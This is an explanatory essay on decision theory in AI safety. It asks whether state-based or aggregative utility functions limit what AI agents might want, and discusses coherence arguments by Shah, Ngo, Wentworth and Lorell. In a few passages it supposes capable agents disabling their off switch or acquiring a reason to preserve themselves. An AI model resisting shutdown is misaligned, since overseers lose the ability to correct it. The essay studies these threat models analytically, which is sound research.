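# State-based and aggregative utility functions as limits on what AI agents might want, and whether they are well defined

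## Why having a utility function rules out no behaviour

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with that function prefers options with a higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and investors, and decision theorists use them to define consistent choice under risk. AI safety researchers borrowed the idea to reason about machines that nobody had yet built. If a very capable AI agent will act as though it maximises a utility function, researchers can perhaps predict some of its behaviour, such as gathering resources or resisting attempts to switch it off.

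Any behaviour, even that of a machine that only twitches, maximises some utility function. Saying that an agent has a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour, and anyone who wants to argue that capable agents will act in a particular way must first limit which utility functions count. Writers on the subject have proposed several limits: that utility depends only on states of the world, that it depends only on the future, or that it is a sum of values over moments, places or persons. Each limit defines a restricted class of utility functions, meant to rule out some goals.

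### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

An outcome is whatever a utility function assigns a number to. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of an apple and a 50% chance of a cherry. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which textbooks now usually give as four axioms:

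- Completeness: of any two lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 makes it indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
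- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above 0.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when A has the higher expected value of u. That expected value is the sum, over all outcomes x, of the probability of x times u(x). The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so au + b represents the same preferences as u whenever a is positive.

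Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. Set u(apple) = 1 and u(cherry) = 0. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between an apple and a cherry exactly as good as getting a banana for sure. If that gamble gives the apple a probability of 0.7, then u(banana) = 0.7. This number describes how the agent trades off risks, rather than a quantity of satisfaction that the agent was already trying to increase.

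A utility function summarises an agent's preferences compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a full record of the agent's choices between guaranteed outcomes has 45 entries. If those choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough to record them. There are infinitely many possible choices between lotteries, and the theorem reduces them all to ten numbers. But the axioms allow any ten numbers. They don't limit which outcomes an agent ranks high or what sort of thing an outcome is.

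### States, histories and policies

The dispute begins with the choice of outcomes. Describing that choice requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that at every time step takes an action, such as a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Its policy is a rule that gives, for each history, the next action or the probability of each possible next action.

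A history can also mean the whole sequence of world-states, actions and observations, which many writers call a "trajectory" or "universe-history". A world-state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward is the number the agent receives at one time step. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1.

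The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies whether outcomes are world-states or whole histories. The agent can prefer one of two routes to the same state only if outcomes are histories, because only then are the routes different outcomes. Treating outcomes as world-states is therefore an assumption about the agent that the four axioms do not imply.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Shah's reply

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any of these fruits for one it prefers. If the agent has an apple, a trader can sell it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then the original apple for the banana and a penny. The agent then has the same apple and three cents less. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better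 in at least one situation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, argued from such cases that a sufficiently optimised agent will appear coherent to humans. They will be unable to tell it from an expected-utility maximiser. His reasoning was that losses like the three cents are visible waste, and the processes that make an agent capable tend to remove waste. A much more capable agent could also spot and correct any failure that a human could spot.

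Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments. The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* sets them out in three steps and disputes the first: theorems show that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies; sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies; so sufficiently advanced agents will be representable as maximising expected utility. (The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies, since it only links axioms to a representation.) Writers usually add that such agents will probably be goal-directed, which is the step that matters for safety. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes goal-directedness as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Little more is needed to get from goal-directedness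 to instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same means, such as survival and resources.

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a system can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum reply to him, condenses his argument into two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that one cannot infer that a system is goal-directed just because its behaviour maximises some utility function. Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, since a machine can twitch to no purpose. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first, which Shah proved with a two-line construction.

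### The construction, worked for a twitching robot

Any policy that involves no randomness maximises expected utility for some utility function. One such function gives a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one that the policy specifies at that point, and utility 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to produce a matching history, however unpredictable its surroundings are, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. A policy that has any chance of acting differently in a situation that actually arises has an expected utility below 1, so the only other optimal policies are those that produce the same behaviour.

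For example, a robot runs for two steps, and at each step its one motor can twitch left (L) or right (R). Its builder tosses a coin three times and wires in the results. The robot will twitch left first, then right. If it had twitched right first, it would then twitch left. That last instruction covers a history that never occurs, but a policy has to specify an action there too. Four histories are possible, and the table shows their utilities in three versions of the construction. The first version, which is Shah's own, gives one point for every step at which the action agrees with the policy.

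| History | One point per agreeing step | One point per step until the first deviation | 1 for full agreement, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| L, L | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R, R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, the history that the robot produces, left and then right, ranks highest. If the coin had landed the other way, a different row would have ranked highest. The robot maximises expected utility even though it has no model of the future and pursues no goal.

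The first two columns differ only in the row R, L. A co-author of the paper by Leike and colleagues pointed out in a comment on Shah's argument that this difference matters. Suppose that the robot could run for three steps, but that a left twitch at the first step pulls out its power lead and ends the run. The policy specifies a left twitch, so a robot that follows it collects one point and stops. A robot that twitched right instead would lose the first point but keep its power, and would score two by agreeing with the policy at the second and third steps. The policy therefore no longer maximises the function in the first column, which was meant to describe it. With only two steps available, the scores tie at one each. Because the function adds up points over time, it can give the agent a reason to preserve itself, even though it was meant to fit a machine with no purposes.

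The fix is to keep utility at 0 on all later steps once the agent has deviated. The history that ends early then scores 1 and the one that deviates scores 0, the same scores as under the all-or-nothing version in the last column. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had assumed the run would not end early, in which case either version works.

A robot that tosses its coin afresh at every step could make either twitch each time, so all four histories are consistent with its policy and all four get utility 1. The robot still maximises expected utility, but in a weaker sense, because every other robot also maximises the expected value of this function. No utility function would make the coin-tossing policy the only optimal one, because the expected utility of a random mixture of actions is an average of their expected utilities, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it. An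 expected-utility maximiser can therefore randomise only between actions it is indifferent between.

None of this applies to a robot built to maximise the number of its twitches, which would have reason to guard its motor and secure its power supply. Shah agrees that a very capable robot of that kind would be dangerous. The robot in the example just twitches. If it breaks down at the second step, the breakdown is part of the history to which the function assigned a 1.

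Shah noted that the construction was not new and that Leike and colleagues had used it for the opposite purpose, to show that a suitable reward function for a well-behaved AI exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, and any policy optimal for this reward will behave as intended. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this guarantees little in practice, because a learned model of the reward must also be able to represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and generalise correctly.

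### Why the argument needs a restricted class

Saying that an agent maximises the expectation of some utility function over histories is vacuous as a restriction, because it excludes no behaviour. Suppose one capable agent disables its off switch as soon as it can, while another presses its own whenever anybody asks. Shah's construction gives a utility function for each, so the premise that capable agents maximise expected utility is true of both and gives no reason to expect the first rather than the second. To predict that an agent will disable its switch, one has to add that its utility function belongs to some narrower set, and then show that agents with utility functions in that set would disable the switch.

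The gap also affects a second common argument, that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would bring about a catastrophe. If a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight error might be assigning 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, which is hardly a disaster. The argument has force when the error concerns a broad feature of what people value, such as whether they care that their experiences correspond to reality. Anyone who makes the argument is therefore assuming that the AI's utility function is built out of such broad features, which is true of only a very particular subset of possible utility functions.

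Shah did not deny that people will probably build goal-directed machines, but he claimed that this expectation rests on facts about AI developers and training rather than on a theorem. Several writers, including Grace, have since defended coherence arguments, but their defences tend to add a restriction of their own. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, for example, counts a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximiser. The twitching robot fails this test, because "it maximises whatever it turns out to do" predicts no twitch before it happens. A contributor to the forum thread *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this* takes the real content of the claim to be that capable agents will behave in ways that simple utility functions explain, as opposed to merely having simple policies, but doubts that the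 usual coherence arguments establish this.

Requiring simplicity does rule out some behaviour. A table that lists a separate, patternless response to every history of left and right twitches needs more than 10⁹⁰ entries after 300 steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one will build such an agent. But the robot that repeats one twitch for ever can still be built, and the simplicity requirement makes it no more goal-directed.

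### How writers use "state-based" and "aggregative"

In alignment writing, "state-based" usually appears in the longer form "a utility function over states". A typical example is the forum essay *Is strong coherence anti-natural*, which describes a strongly coherent system as one whose decisions approximate the maximisation of "a single fixed utility function over states". Shah used "states" for snapshots of the world at a particular time and contrasted them with universe-histories, as did Richard Ngo when he later separated two definitions of coherence. In all these uses, the value of a state-based utility function depends on world-states and not on the path by which the world reached them. The phrase doesn't specify which moment's state counts (the last one, each in turn, or some chosen date) or how much a description of the state includes. One critic of Shah proposed considering only states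 that contain no log of the agent's past actions. This restriction implies that if states did contain such a log, a utility function over them could depend on the path.

"Aggregative" is even less clear, because alignment writing seems to have no agreed definition of "aggregative utility function" and also uses the adjective in other senses. *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles*, for instance, uses it for rules for a social planner, and contrasts those rules with utilitarian ones, which tell the planner to maximise a social utility function. People who argue about AI goals mean something closer to sliding a small window along a history, judging each view through the window separately, and adding up the verdicts. A window one time step wide gives the rewards of reinforcement learning, and a window the size of a person gives total utilitarianism.

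Economics does have an exact definition. Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2015), in *Choice under aggregate uncertainty*, consider profiles s = (s₁, …, sₙ), which list one result for each of n persons, assets or other coordinates, with n at least 3. A utility function is aggregative in their sense if it has the form

U(s) = u( (v₁(s₁) + … + vₙ(sₙ)) / n ),

where each v gives a value to one coordinate and u is an increasing function of the average. They prove that, under some technical conditions, an agent's preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy expected utility and a condition called separability: where two profiles agree on some coordinates, the agent's ranking of them does not depend on what the shared values are. If u is a straight line, the function is also additively separable, which is to say that it is a plain sum.

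Under certainty the outer function u makes no difference, since any increasing function of the average ranks the profiles in the same order. Under risk it can make a large difference, as in the economists' example of two treatments. The first cures every patient with probability one half and otherwise kills them all, while the second cures exactly half of them. If a recovery counts as 1 and a death as 0, a plain sum gives both treatments an expected score of 0.5. If u is the square root, the first still scores 0.5, but the second scores about 0.71. The economists' class therefore includes agents that care whether misfortunes strike together, which the plain sum excludes. Arguments about AI goals mostly rely on the plain sum, so from here on an aggregative utility function means a sum, possibly weighted, of values given separately to parts of a history (moments, regions or persons).

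### Four questions for any proposed class

A definition of a class of utility functions should let us determine whether any given function belongs to it. The first column of the table shows how easily a definition can fail this test. Shah's step-by-step function is a sum with one term for each moment, but each term depends on everything that happened before that moment. Whether the function counts as aggregative depends on what information may be used to value a "part", so a definition must specify this to define a class.

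To test whether a class of utility functions excludes any behaviour, we can set random policies aside and ask whether, for each remaining policy, some function in the class ranks it strictly above every policy that behaves differently. If so, the class is vacuous. The class of all utility functions over histories is vacuous by this standard, as the robot example shows. Asking only whether each policy maximises some function in the class would be less informative, because every policy maximises a function that gives every outcome the same number, and that function is state-based, aggregative and meets almost any other condition.

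A third question is whether the class includes the goals that people have. The unrestricted class trivially does. A narrow class may exclude a goal as ordinary as keeping a promise, and then it describes neither human beings nor an AI that shares their aims. A class that does better on the second question tends to do worse on this one, because someone might have a reason for any behaviour it excludes.

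The last question is whether there is reason to expect an AI's goals to lie in the class. A definition can be exact, exclude a lot and keep every human goal, yet still be irrelevant if nothing in how people build and train AI systems leads to goals of that kind. Unlike the other questions, this one needs evidence about what developers reward, what customers pay for and what training produces, which more careful definitions can't provide.

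## Utility that depends only on the state of the world

The phrase "a utility function over states" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the times at which the state matters. For example, a harbour master who wants her harbour full of boats may want it full on Sunday night when the season closes, on Saturday for the festival, or on as many days as possible. The definition of strong coherence given earlier, which also appears in the forum essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, fits all three.

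### Three readings of "over states"

Suppose a history passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, one at each time step, and a function v gives every possible state a number. The phrase can then mean any of the following:

- The final-state reading: U = v(sₙ).
- The dated reading: U = v(sₖ), for a step k fixed in advance.
- The visited-states reading: U = v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(sₙ), perhaps with later terms discounted.

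The harbour master has three plans for the weekend, each starting from an empty harbour. Let v be the number of boats.

| Plan | Boats on Friday, Saturday, Sunday | Final state (Sunday) | Dated state (Saturday) | Visited states (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0, 4, 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Each reading gives a different best plan, although v is the same in all of them. The readings also differ in how long the agent's preferences last. A harbour master with the dated utility function has none once Saturday is over, and so would have no reason to put out a fire on Sunday.

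The visited-states reading fits the usual definition of "state-based" least well, because the value of a history depends on the path. Two weekends that both end with three boats can have different totals. But the path can't change what each state is worth, and without discounting, the order of the states doesn't affect the total. The dated reading is a special case of this one if the description of a state includes the date, because v can then be zero on every day but Saturday.

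Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give an exact definition of the final-state reading. They add one condition, path-obliviousness, to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Take two lotteries over histories that begin in the same state. The agent's preference between them must survive any change to the routes and to the shared starting state, provided each lottery keeps its probabilities of ending in each state. The same must hold when the lotteries are parts of larger gambles. If every state is reachable from some one state, an agent meets all these conditions exactly when there is a function φ such that

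utility of a history = φ(last state) − φ(first state).

When the starting state is fixed, φ(first state) is a constant, so the agent ranks histories by their last state alone. Any round trip has utility 0, and a slow route has the same utility as a fast one to the same state. The authors' examples of activities in which only the result matters include chess and tennis, whereas the whole performance matters in gymnastics, figure skating and diving.

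The same paper sets out two conditions weaker than path-obliviousness. Memorylessness requires that the agent's preferences between possible continuations do not depend on how it reached its present state, though the agent may still care about what happens after that state and not just where it ends up. Additivity is stronger than memorylessness and yields the sums of rewards standard in reinforcement learning. Because path-obliviousness implies additivity, a final-state utility function is also a sum of rewards, in which each step's reward is the change in φ.

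All three readings exclude some behaviour, at least when states keep no record of the past. Suppose a robot moves one place left or right along a rail at each step, and the state is its position. Left-right and right-left both end where the robot began, so neither a function of the final state nor a function of the state at the second step can rank one above the other. The visited-states reading can, because the two routes pass through different places. But without discounting, it can't rank left-right-right-left above or below right-left-left-right, since both routes visit the same places equally often.

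### Ngo's two definitions of coherent behaviour

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences between hypothetical lotteries at a single moment, but Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent is about behaviour observed over time. Richard Ngo pointed out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that the claim therefore needs a definition of coherence that the axioms don't supply, and he offered two.

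His world-state definition takes outcomes to be snapshots of the universe at an instant. Whenever the agent acts, it chooses between lotteries over such snapshots. Its behaviour is coherent if one consistent set of preferences fits all of its choices, and if some assignment of values to states satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = v(s) + the highest expected V(s′) that any available action offers,

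where s′ is the next state. A state's total worth V(s) is thus its own fixed value plus the expected worth of the best course of action from there, and a coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected worth. This is the visited-states reading, without discounting and over an endless future. Ngo stipulated that no infinite utilities arise.

The trajectory definition treats each outcome as a complete way the universe could play out from beginning to end. A coherent agent's choices may then depend on the past in any way, and by Shah's construction no set of observed choices can be incoherent.

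Ngo illustrated the difference with an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. (The example has an ancestor in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, which credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the remark that someone with circular preferences between San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.) Suppose the agent could also have stayed put in each city, and measure worth in dollars. If its choices were the best available, then

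V(San Jose) − 50 ≥ V(San Francisco),
V(Berkeley) − 50 ≥ V(San Jose),
V(San Francisco) − 50 ≥ V(Berkeley).

If we add the three lines, the values of the cities cancel and leave −150 ≥ 0, which is false. No values for the three cities can justify the trip, so the world-state definition counts it as incoherent. Under the trajectory definition, the trip can be coherent because the agent may like travelling in circles. Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky cannot have meant preferences over trajectories, because Yudkowsky uses such loops as examples of incoherence.

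The contradiction depends on each city being worth the same amount every day. A saleswoman who lives in San Francisco and has appointments in San Jose on Monday and Berkeley on Tuesday could sensibly make the same trip and pay the same fares. For her, V(San Jose) on Monday and V(San Jose) on Tuesday are different numbers, so the terms no longer cancel. One can describe her utility function as a sum of dated values, or as a function of states that include the date. Either way, it's an ordinary utility function over states, and it makes the standard example of incoherent behavior coherent.

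Ngo himself raised a related worry that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Blackmail or brain damage could change a person's utility function, and some people might choose to change their own. He didn't put much weight on this, because an agent with more power to carry out its wishes loses more if those wishes change, so he expected very capable agents to keep theirs mostly stable. He was more troubled that the world-state definition excludes some reasonable goals and that, in practice, no two states are ever quite the same. He concluded that it would be better to predict behaviour using Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness than using formal coherence.

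Ngo later added a note at the top of the essay saying that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful. He still stood by his general argument but was rethinking the details. One reason for doubt is that the definitions leave a large gap between them. An agent that cares only about how things end, or only about a particular date, fits the world-state definition awkwardly, and the trajectory definition includes it only because that definition excludes nothing.

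### A theorem about final states

In 2024 the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result about agents that care only about the final state of the world. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and the action together determine the next state. The agent can choose its action based on the state and the time. Only the state at a final time T earns reward. If all final states are worth the same, every policy is optimal, and Wentworth and Lorell set that case aside as trivial.

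An agent reveals a preference for A over B when it could move to either and moves to A. By the theorem, some policies are optimal only in the trivial case, and these are exactly the policies whose revealed preferences are inconsistent between all the final states, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

The three cities show how this works. Let travel be free, let the agent go from any city to any other or stay where it is, and suppose it has one move left. Its policy is to keep circling: from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, from Berkeley to San Francisco. The choice it makes in San Francisco is optimal only if San Jose is worth at least as much as the other two cities. Its choice in San Jose requires the same of Berkeley, and its choice in Berkeley the same of San Francisco. All three must therefore be worth the same, which is the trivial case. (The authors' own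 example is an agent that always stays put although it could reach any state, so that every state would have to be the best one.)

If one instruction changes so that an agent in San Jose stays there, the cities need not all have the same value. The agent still goes from San Francisco to San Jose, and from Berkeley to San Francisco. San Francisco and San Jose must have the same value, because the agent picks each of them when the other is available. But it never picks Berkeley, so the policy is optimal if Berkeley is worth 0 and the other two cities are worth 1.

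For longer journeys, the proof works back from the end. Each earlier state gets the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

V[S, t] = the highest V[S′, t+1] among the states S′ reachable from S in one step.

Suppose that at some time the agent would move to A rather than B from one state, but to B rather than A from another. Then A and B must have equal value at that time, and so must the final states that the policy leads to from each. These ties sort the final states into groups. Preferences between groups can't be circular, because states in a circle would be tied and so belong to the same group. The groups can therefore be ranked, with each group's rank as its value. The values are all equal only when all the final states fall into a single group.

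The theorem excludes some behaviour but requires very little consistency. Suppose an agent moves among 999 of a thousand cities without any pattern but never enters the last one. If the last city has utility 0 and all the others have utility 1, the agent's policy is optimal. The agent fails the stricter test described earlier, because many other policies do just as well.

The theorem also compares what an agent would do in different states at the same time, but a single run passes through only one state at a time. In a world without chance, one run can never reveal an inconsistency, because a utility function that gives 1 to the run's final state and 0 to every other state always fits it. To find an inconsistency, an observer must know the policy or watch the agent start from several states.

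Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, added a condition in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes ever meet, there is only one way to reach each final state, so every route is the best way to reach its final state. A second commenter illustrated the condition with a building that has a front door, a side door and two prize rooms. An agent that would go to room A from the front door but to room B from the side door has inconsistent preferences between the rooms. But if the final state also includes which door the agent used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different outcomes, and the same behaviour is optimal if the outcomes are assigned suitable values.

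The theorem also depends on setting the earlier rewards to zero. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if those rewards can be chosen freely, any policy can be made optimal by rewarding whatever it does at each step by enough to outweigh everything later. Those rewards would have to attach to actions, not just to the resulting states, because in a fully connected world, always staying put is optimal only if all the states tie at each step, even if visits along the way have value. Wentworth and Lorell compare their result to electric fields, which can take any form given a suitable arrangement of charges but are much more restricted in a vacuum, away from the charges. They argue that coherence similarly constrains behaviour at a distance from whatever the goal directly concerns. Asked in the comments whether the result would survive if a fixed intermediate moment also had value, one participant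 replied that it would, provided that long stretches without reward remained.

Wentworth and Lorell call the absence of uncertainty the most important sense in which the theorem is a toy. Adding randomness to the transitions is easy, but uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof", because it no longer makes sense to give values to earlier states. An agent might also store information in the world for later, as people do when they write notes to themselves, so a detour that looks pointless could be worth making. A full theorem would have to derive the agent's probabilities as well as its values. This is a serious limitation, since an agent that learns about the world through a camera or a text terminal never sees the whole state.

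They expect other features to carry over. The result doesn't depend on a trader exploiting the agent, and it also holds approximately. If a policy comes within some margin of the best achievable value and chooses inconsistently between A and B, their values differ by at most about that margin. One commenter objected that the theorem begins with values for outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually begin with preferences and derive the values. That description is fair, since the proof shows what follows if an agent cares about final states but gives no reason to think that an agent will.

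### Goals that the class leaves out

Ngo illustrated what the world-state definition excludes with the goal of writing a book that will have at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world in any single year doesn't settle whether this goal has been achieved, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. The final-state and dated readings therefore both fail to capture it. Ngo was referring to macroscopic facts. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact present state of the universe contains its whole past in principle, and then preferences over states have all the problems of preferences over trajectories.

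Counting the years in which somebody reads the book does not rescue the visited-states reading. An unbroken run gets the highest total, but the count can rank risky options wrongly. If the author must choose between 999 years of readers for certain and a coin toss between 1,000 years and 900, the sum favours the certain option, by 999 to 950. But an author who wants an unbroken millennium should take the coin toss, because the other option is sure to fall short.

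Shah gave Ngo a second example, a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song. She would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Yet the final state, including her memory, could be the same as after a complete performance, so a utility function that depends only on the final state must assign both the same utility. Summing utility over all visited states would include every note, but if each state records only the current note, an undiscounted sum gives the same total when the song is played backwards.

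Losing rules about one's own conduct matters more, because almost everyone has some. Ngo thought that both deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, and virtue ethicists, who judge by character, care about trajectories rather than states. For example, a woman might refuse to lie. A final-state function can penalize a lie only through the traces it leaves, so a lie that everyone has forgotten carries no penalty. If the function instead counts every state visited, it can penalize each moment at which she is lying, but then she should tell one lie today if that would prevent her from telling two tomorrow, which many people who refuse to lie would not accept.

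In the forum thread *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*, Ngo argued that utility theory makes deontological goals look very complicated, although plenty of people have them. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, replied that deontological ethics labels actions as good or bad, so it is essentially about policies and is better described in those terms. He added that such ethics is easier to copy, and that people find it easier to trust an agent they can predict. His answer explains why people with deontological goals are hard to describe with a utility function over states, but it doesn't show that such a function can describe them.

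Ngo's last example comes from Eric Drexler's proposal for "comprehensive AI services", in which AI systems perform tasks within limits on time and resources. Ngo held that individual world-states can't express such limits. This is the weakest of his cases, because if the final state includes a clock and an electricity meter, a final-state function can penalise a job that ran late or used too much power.

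The approach in the clock and meter examples can be generalised. When an agent's goals depend on the past, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state. If the state included a tally of the years in which the book had a reader, the thousand-year goal would depend only on the final state. A record of the notes played would do the same for the song. But the class of state-based utility functions excludes behaviour only because some histories end in the same state, and every such addition gives different final states to histories that used to share one. A complete log of the past would bring every human goal back into the class, but it would also bring in the twitching robot's goal.

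### Whether the world has a state at a moment

All three readings assume that the world has a state at a given moment, which Demski questioned in the same forum thread. Ngo had said that treating states as outcomes makes it "inherently a mess" to model a series of decisions. Demski agreed that utility should not depend on states in that way, and added that a simple notion of "state" is not quite right because of relativity. Two observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are happening at the same time without either being mistaken, so there is no single correct way to divide the history of the universe into moments.

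Ngo called the objection from relativity a type error, meaning that it mixes up different kinds of thing, because agents are at a much higher level of abstraction than relativity. If agents think in terms of states, a model of their goals should involve states, whether or not those states correspond to physics.

Demski answered that states are a way of organising a model of the world, so they are not so far removed from physics. In his view, relativity suggests to designers that an agent built to think in states will ultimately have something wrong with it, because states carry restrictive assumptions about time. It also suggests a prediction that agents of different origins won't all end up thinking in states, since doing so does not reflect the world perfectly. He conceded that the point was pedantic for most purposes, and said he would press it only if somebody made a state-based model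 a central assumption in proving a significant claim about rational agents.

Ngo still disagreed with the prediction. Human beings can reason about relativity, but their intuitions and goals barely reflect it, because everyday problems shaped those intuitions. He expected artificial agents, too, to adopt whatever way of thinking suits most of the problems they face. Another participant observed that no realistic agent can think in terms of detailed world-states anyway, which made relativity a comparatively minor problem.

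Two people who pass each other at the speed of an airliner disagree about what is happening "now" on the far side of the Earth by less than a ten-millionth of a second. If they pass at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, they disagree about the present moment at the nearest star by nearly four hours. Ngo's reply is therefore persuasive for agents whose concerns are confined to this planet. For an agent with plans for several star systems, "the state of the world at noon" needs a convention about whose noon it is, and the agent could rank the same two histories differently under different conventions.

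## How finely outcomes may be told apart

The behaviour that a utility function over states rules out depends on how much of the past each state records. If every state records the whole past, a short proof shows that requiring a utility function over states rules out nothing.

### States that record the whole past

Suppose every run lasts n steps and each state includes a log of all earlier states and actions. Let U be any function that gives each history a number.

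1. Because of the log, each final state belongs to exactly one history.
2. Let v(final state) be the value of U for the history in its log. By step 1, no final state needs two different values, so U is a function of the final state.
3. Pay a reward of 0 at every step before the last, and v(final state) at the last. The return is 0 + … + 0 + v(final state) = U, so U is also a sum of rewards. With a discount factor γ, a last reward of v/γⁿ⁻¹ gives the same total.

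The proof works for every U, including Shah's function for the twitching robot. For example, the robot on a rail moves one place left (L) or right (R) at each of two steps, and the function to reproduce could give 1 to left-then-right and 0 to every other sequence.

| History | Utility | Final position | Final state with a log | Rewards at steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, R | 1 | 0 | at 0, by L then R | 0, 1 |
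| L, L | 0 | −2 | at −2, by L then L | 0, 0 |
| R, L | 0 | 0 | at 0, by R then L | 0, 0 |
| R, R | 0 | +2 | at +2, by R then R | 0, 0 |

If the state is only a position, the first and third histories end in the same state, which would need both utility 1 and utility 0. If the state also includes the log, there are four final states and no conflict. The log doesn't have to be written. Here the final position and the direction of the first move are enough to reconstruct the whole run, and a scuff mark on the rail might show that direction.

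The gap between the two descriptions widens quickly as the robot takes more steps. After ten steps, it has 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible positions. A utility function over final positions therefore assigns 11 values, while one over logged states assigns 1,024.

The proof works only if the run has a last step. In an endless run, some functions of histories aren't sums of rewards even when the log is perfect. For example, suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it presses a button infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If rewards based on the log so far always added up to this utility, the agent could leave the button alone until the running total fell below 1/3, which must happen because the total would tend to 0 if it never pressed again. It could then press at every step until the total rose above 2/3, which must also happen, and keep alternating in this way. The agent would press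 infinitely often, so its total should settle at 1, but the total would keep falling below 1/3, so no such rewards exist. The exception is small, since any behaviour that people can observe is finite.

### Ngo's returning traveller

Ngo came to the same difficulty by way of ordinary life. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* he pointed out that the agent who pays to circle three cities doesn't return to quite the state it left. It is slightly older, it may be sunburned, it remembers the trip, and the sun has moved. Call the original state F and the new one F′. The contradiction derived earlier needed the last fare to buy F. If it buys F′, the three inequalities add up to

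V(F′) ≥ V(F) + 150,

which an agent satisfies if it values being in San Francisco after the trip at $150 more than being there before it. Every choice an agent ever makes is between new states, which differ from all earlier ones at least in the agent's memories. Ngo inferred that no series of choices can reveal incoherent preferences over states, just as none can reveal incoherent preferences over trajectories.

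An agent that circled forever would have to value each return $150 more than the last. If its values all fell within a range of $10,000, it could complete at most 66 laps. But the axioms don't fix the width of the range, so this limits the agent only if there is an independent reason to think the range is narrow.

People rarely notice the problem because they ignore small differences. Ngo's example is a person who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Most observers would call this inconsistent, but strictly speaking the second offer leads to a different state, in which the person has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. People also treat two evenings as the same if they differ only in the pattern of static on a television screen. But an agent could care immensely about the static without violating any coherence condition.

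Some small differences matter, however. Ngo noted that a few bits of information gained by exploring can be extremely valuable, so he counted memories as part of the state. Otherwise, an agent that went from a good place to a bad one and back in order to learn something would have looked incoherent.

The Bellman equation can account for such memories without giving them any value of their own. Suppose the traveller learns in Berkeley the combination of a safe at home that contains $1,000. Being at home can have the same fixed value v before and after the trip, while its total worth V rises by up to $1,000 because the traveller can now open the safe. So one can require v to ignore memories and still count the trip as sensible. Under this requirement, the round trip is incoherent only if the later use of whatever the traveller brought back is worth less than the $150 in fares. To show this,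 an observer must know how the traveller can use the memories, which is much harder than adding up fares.

### Coarse states

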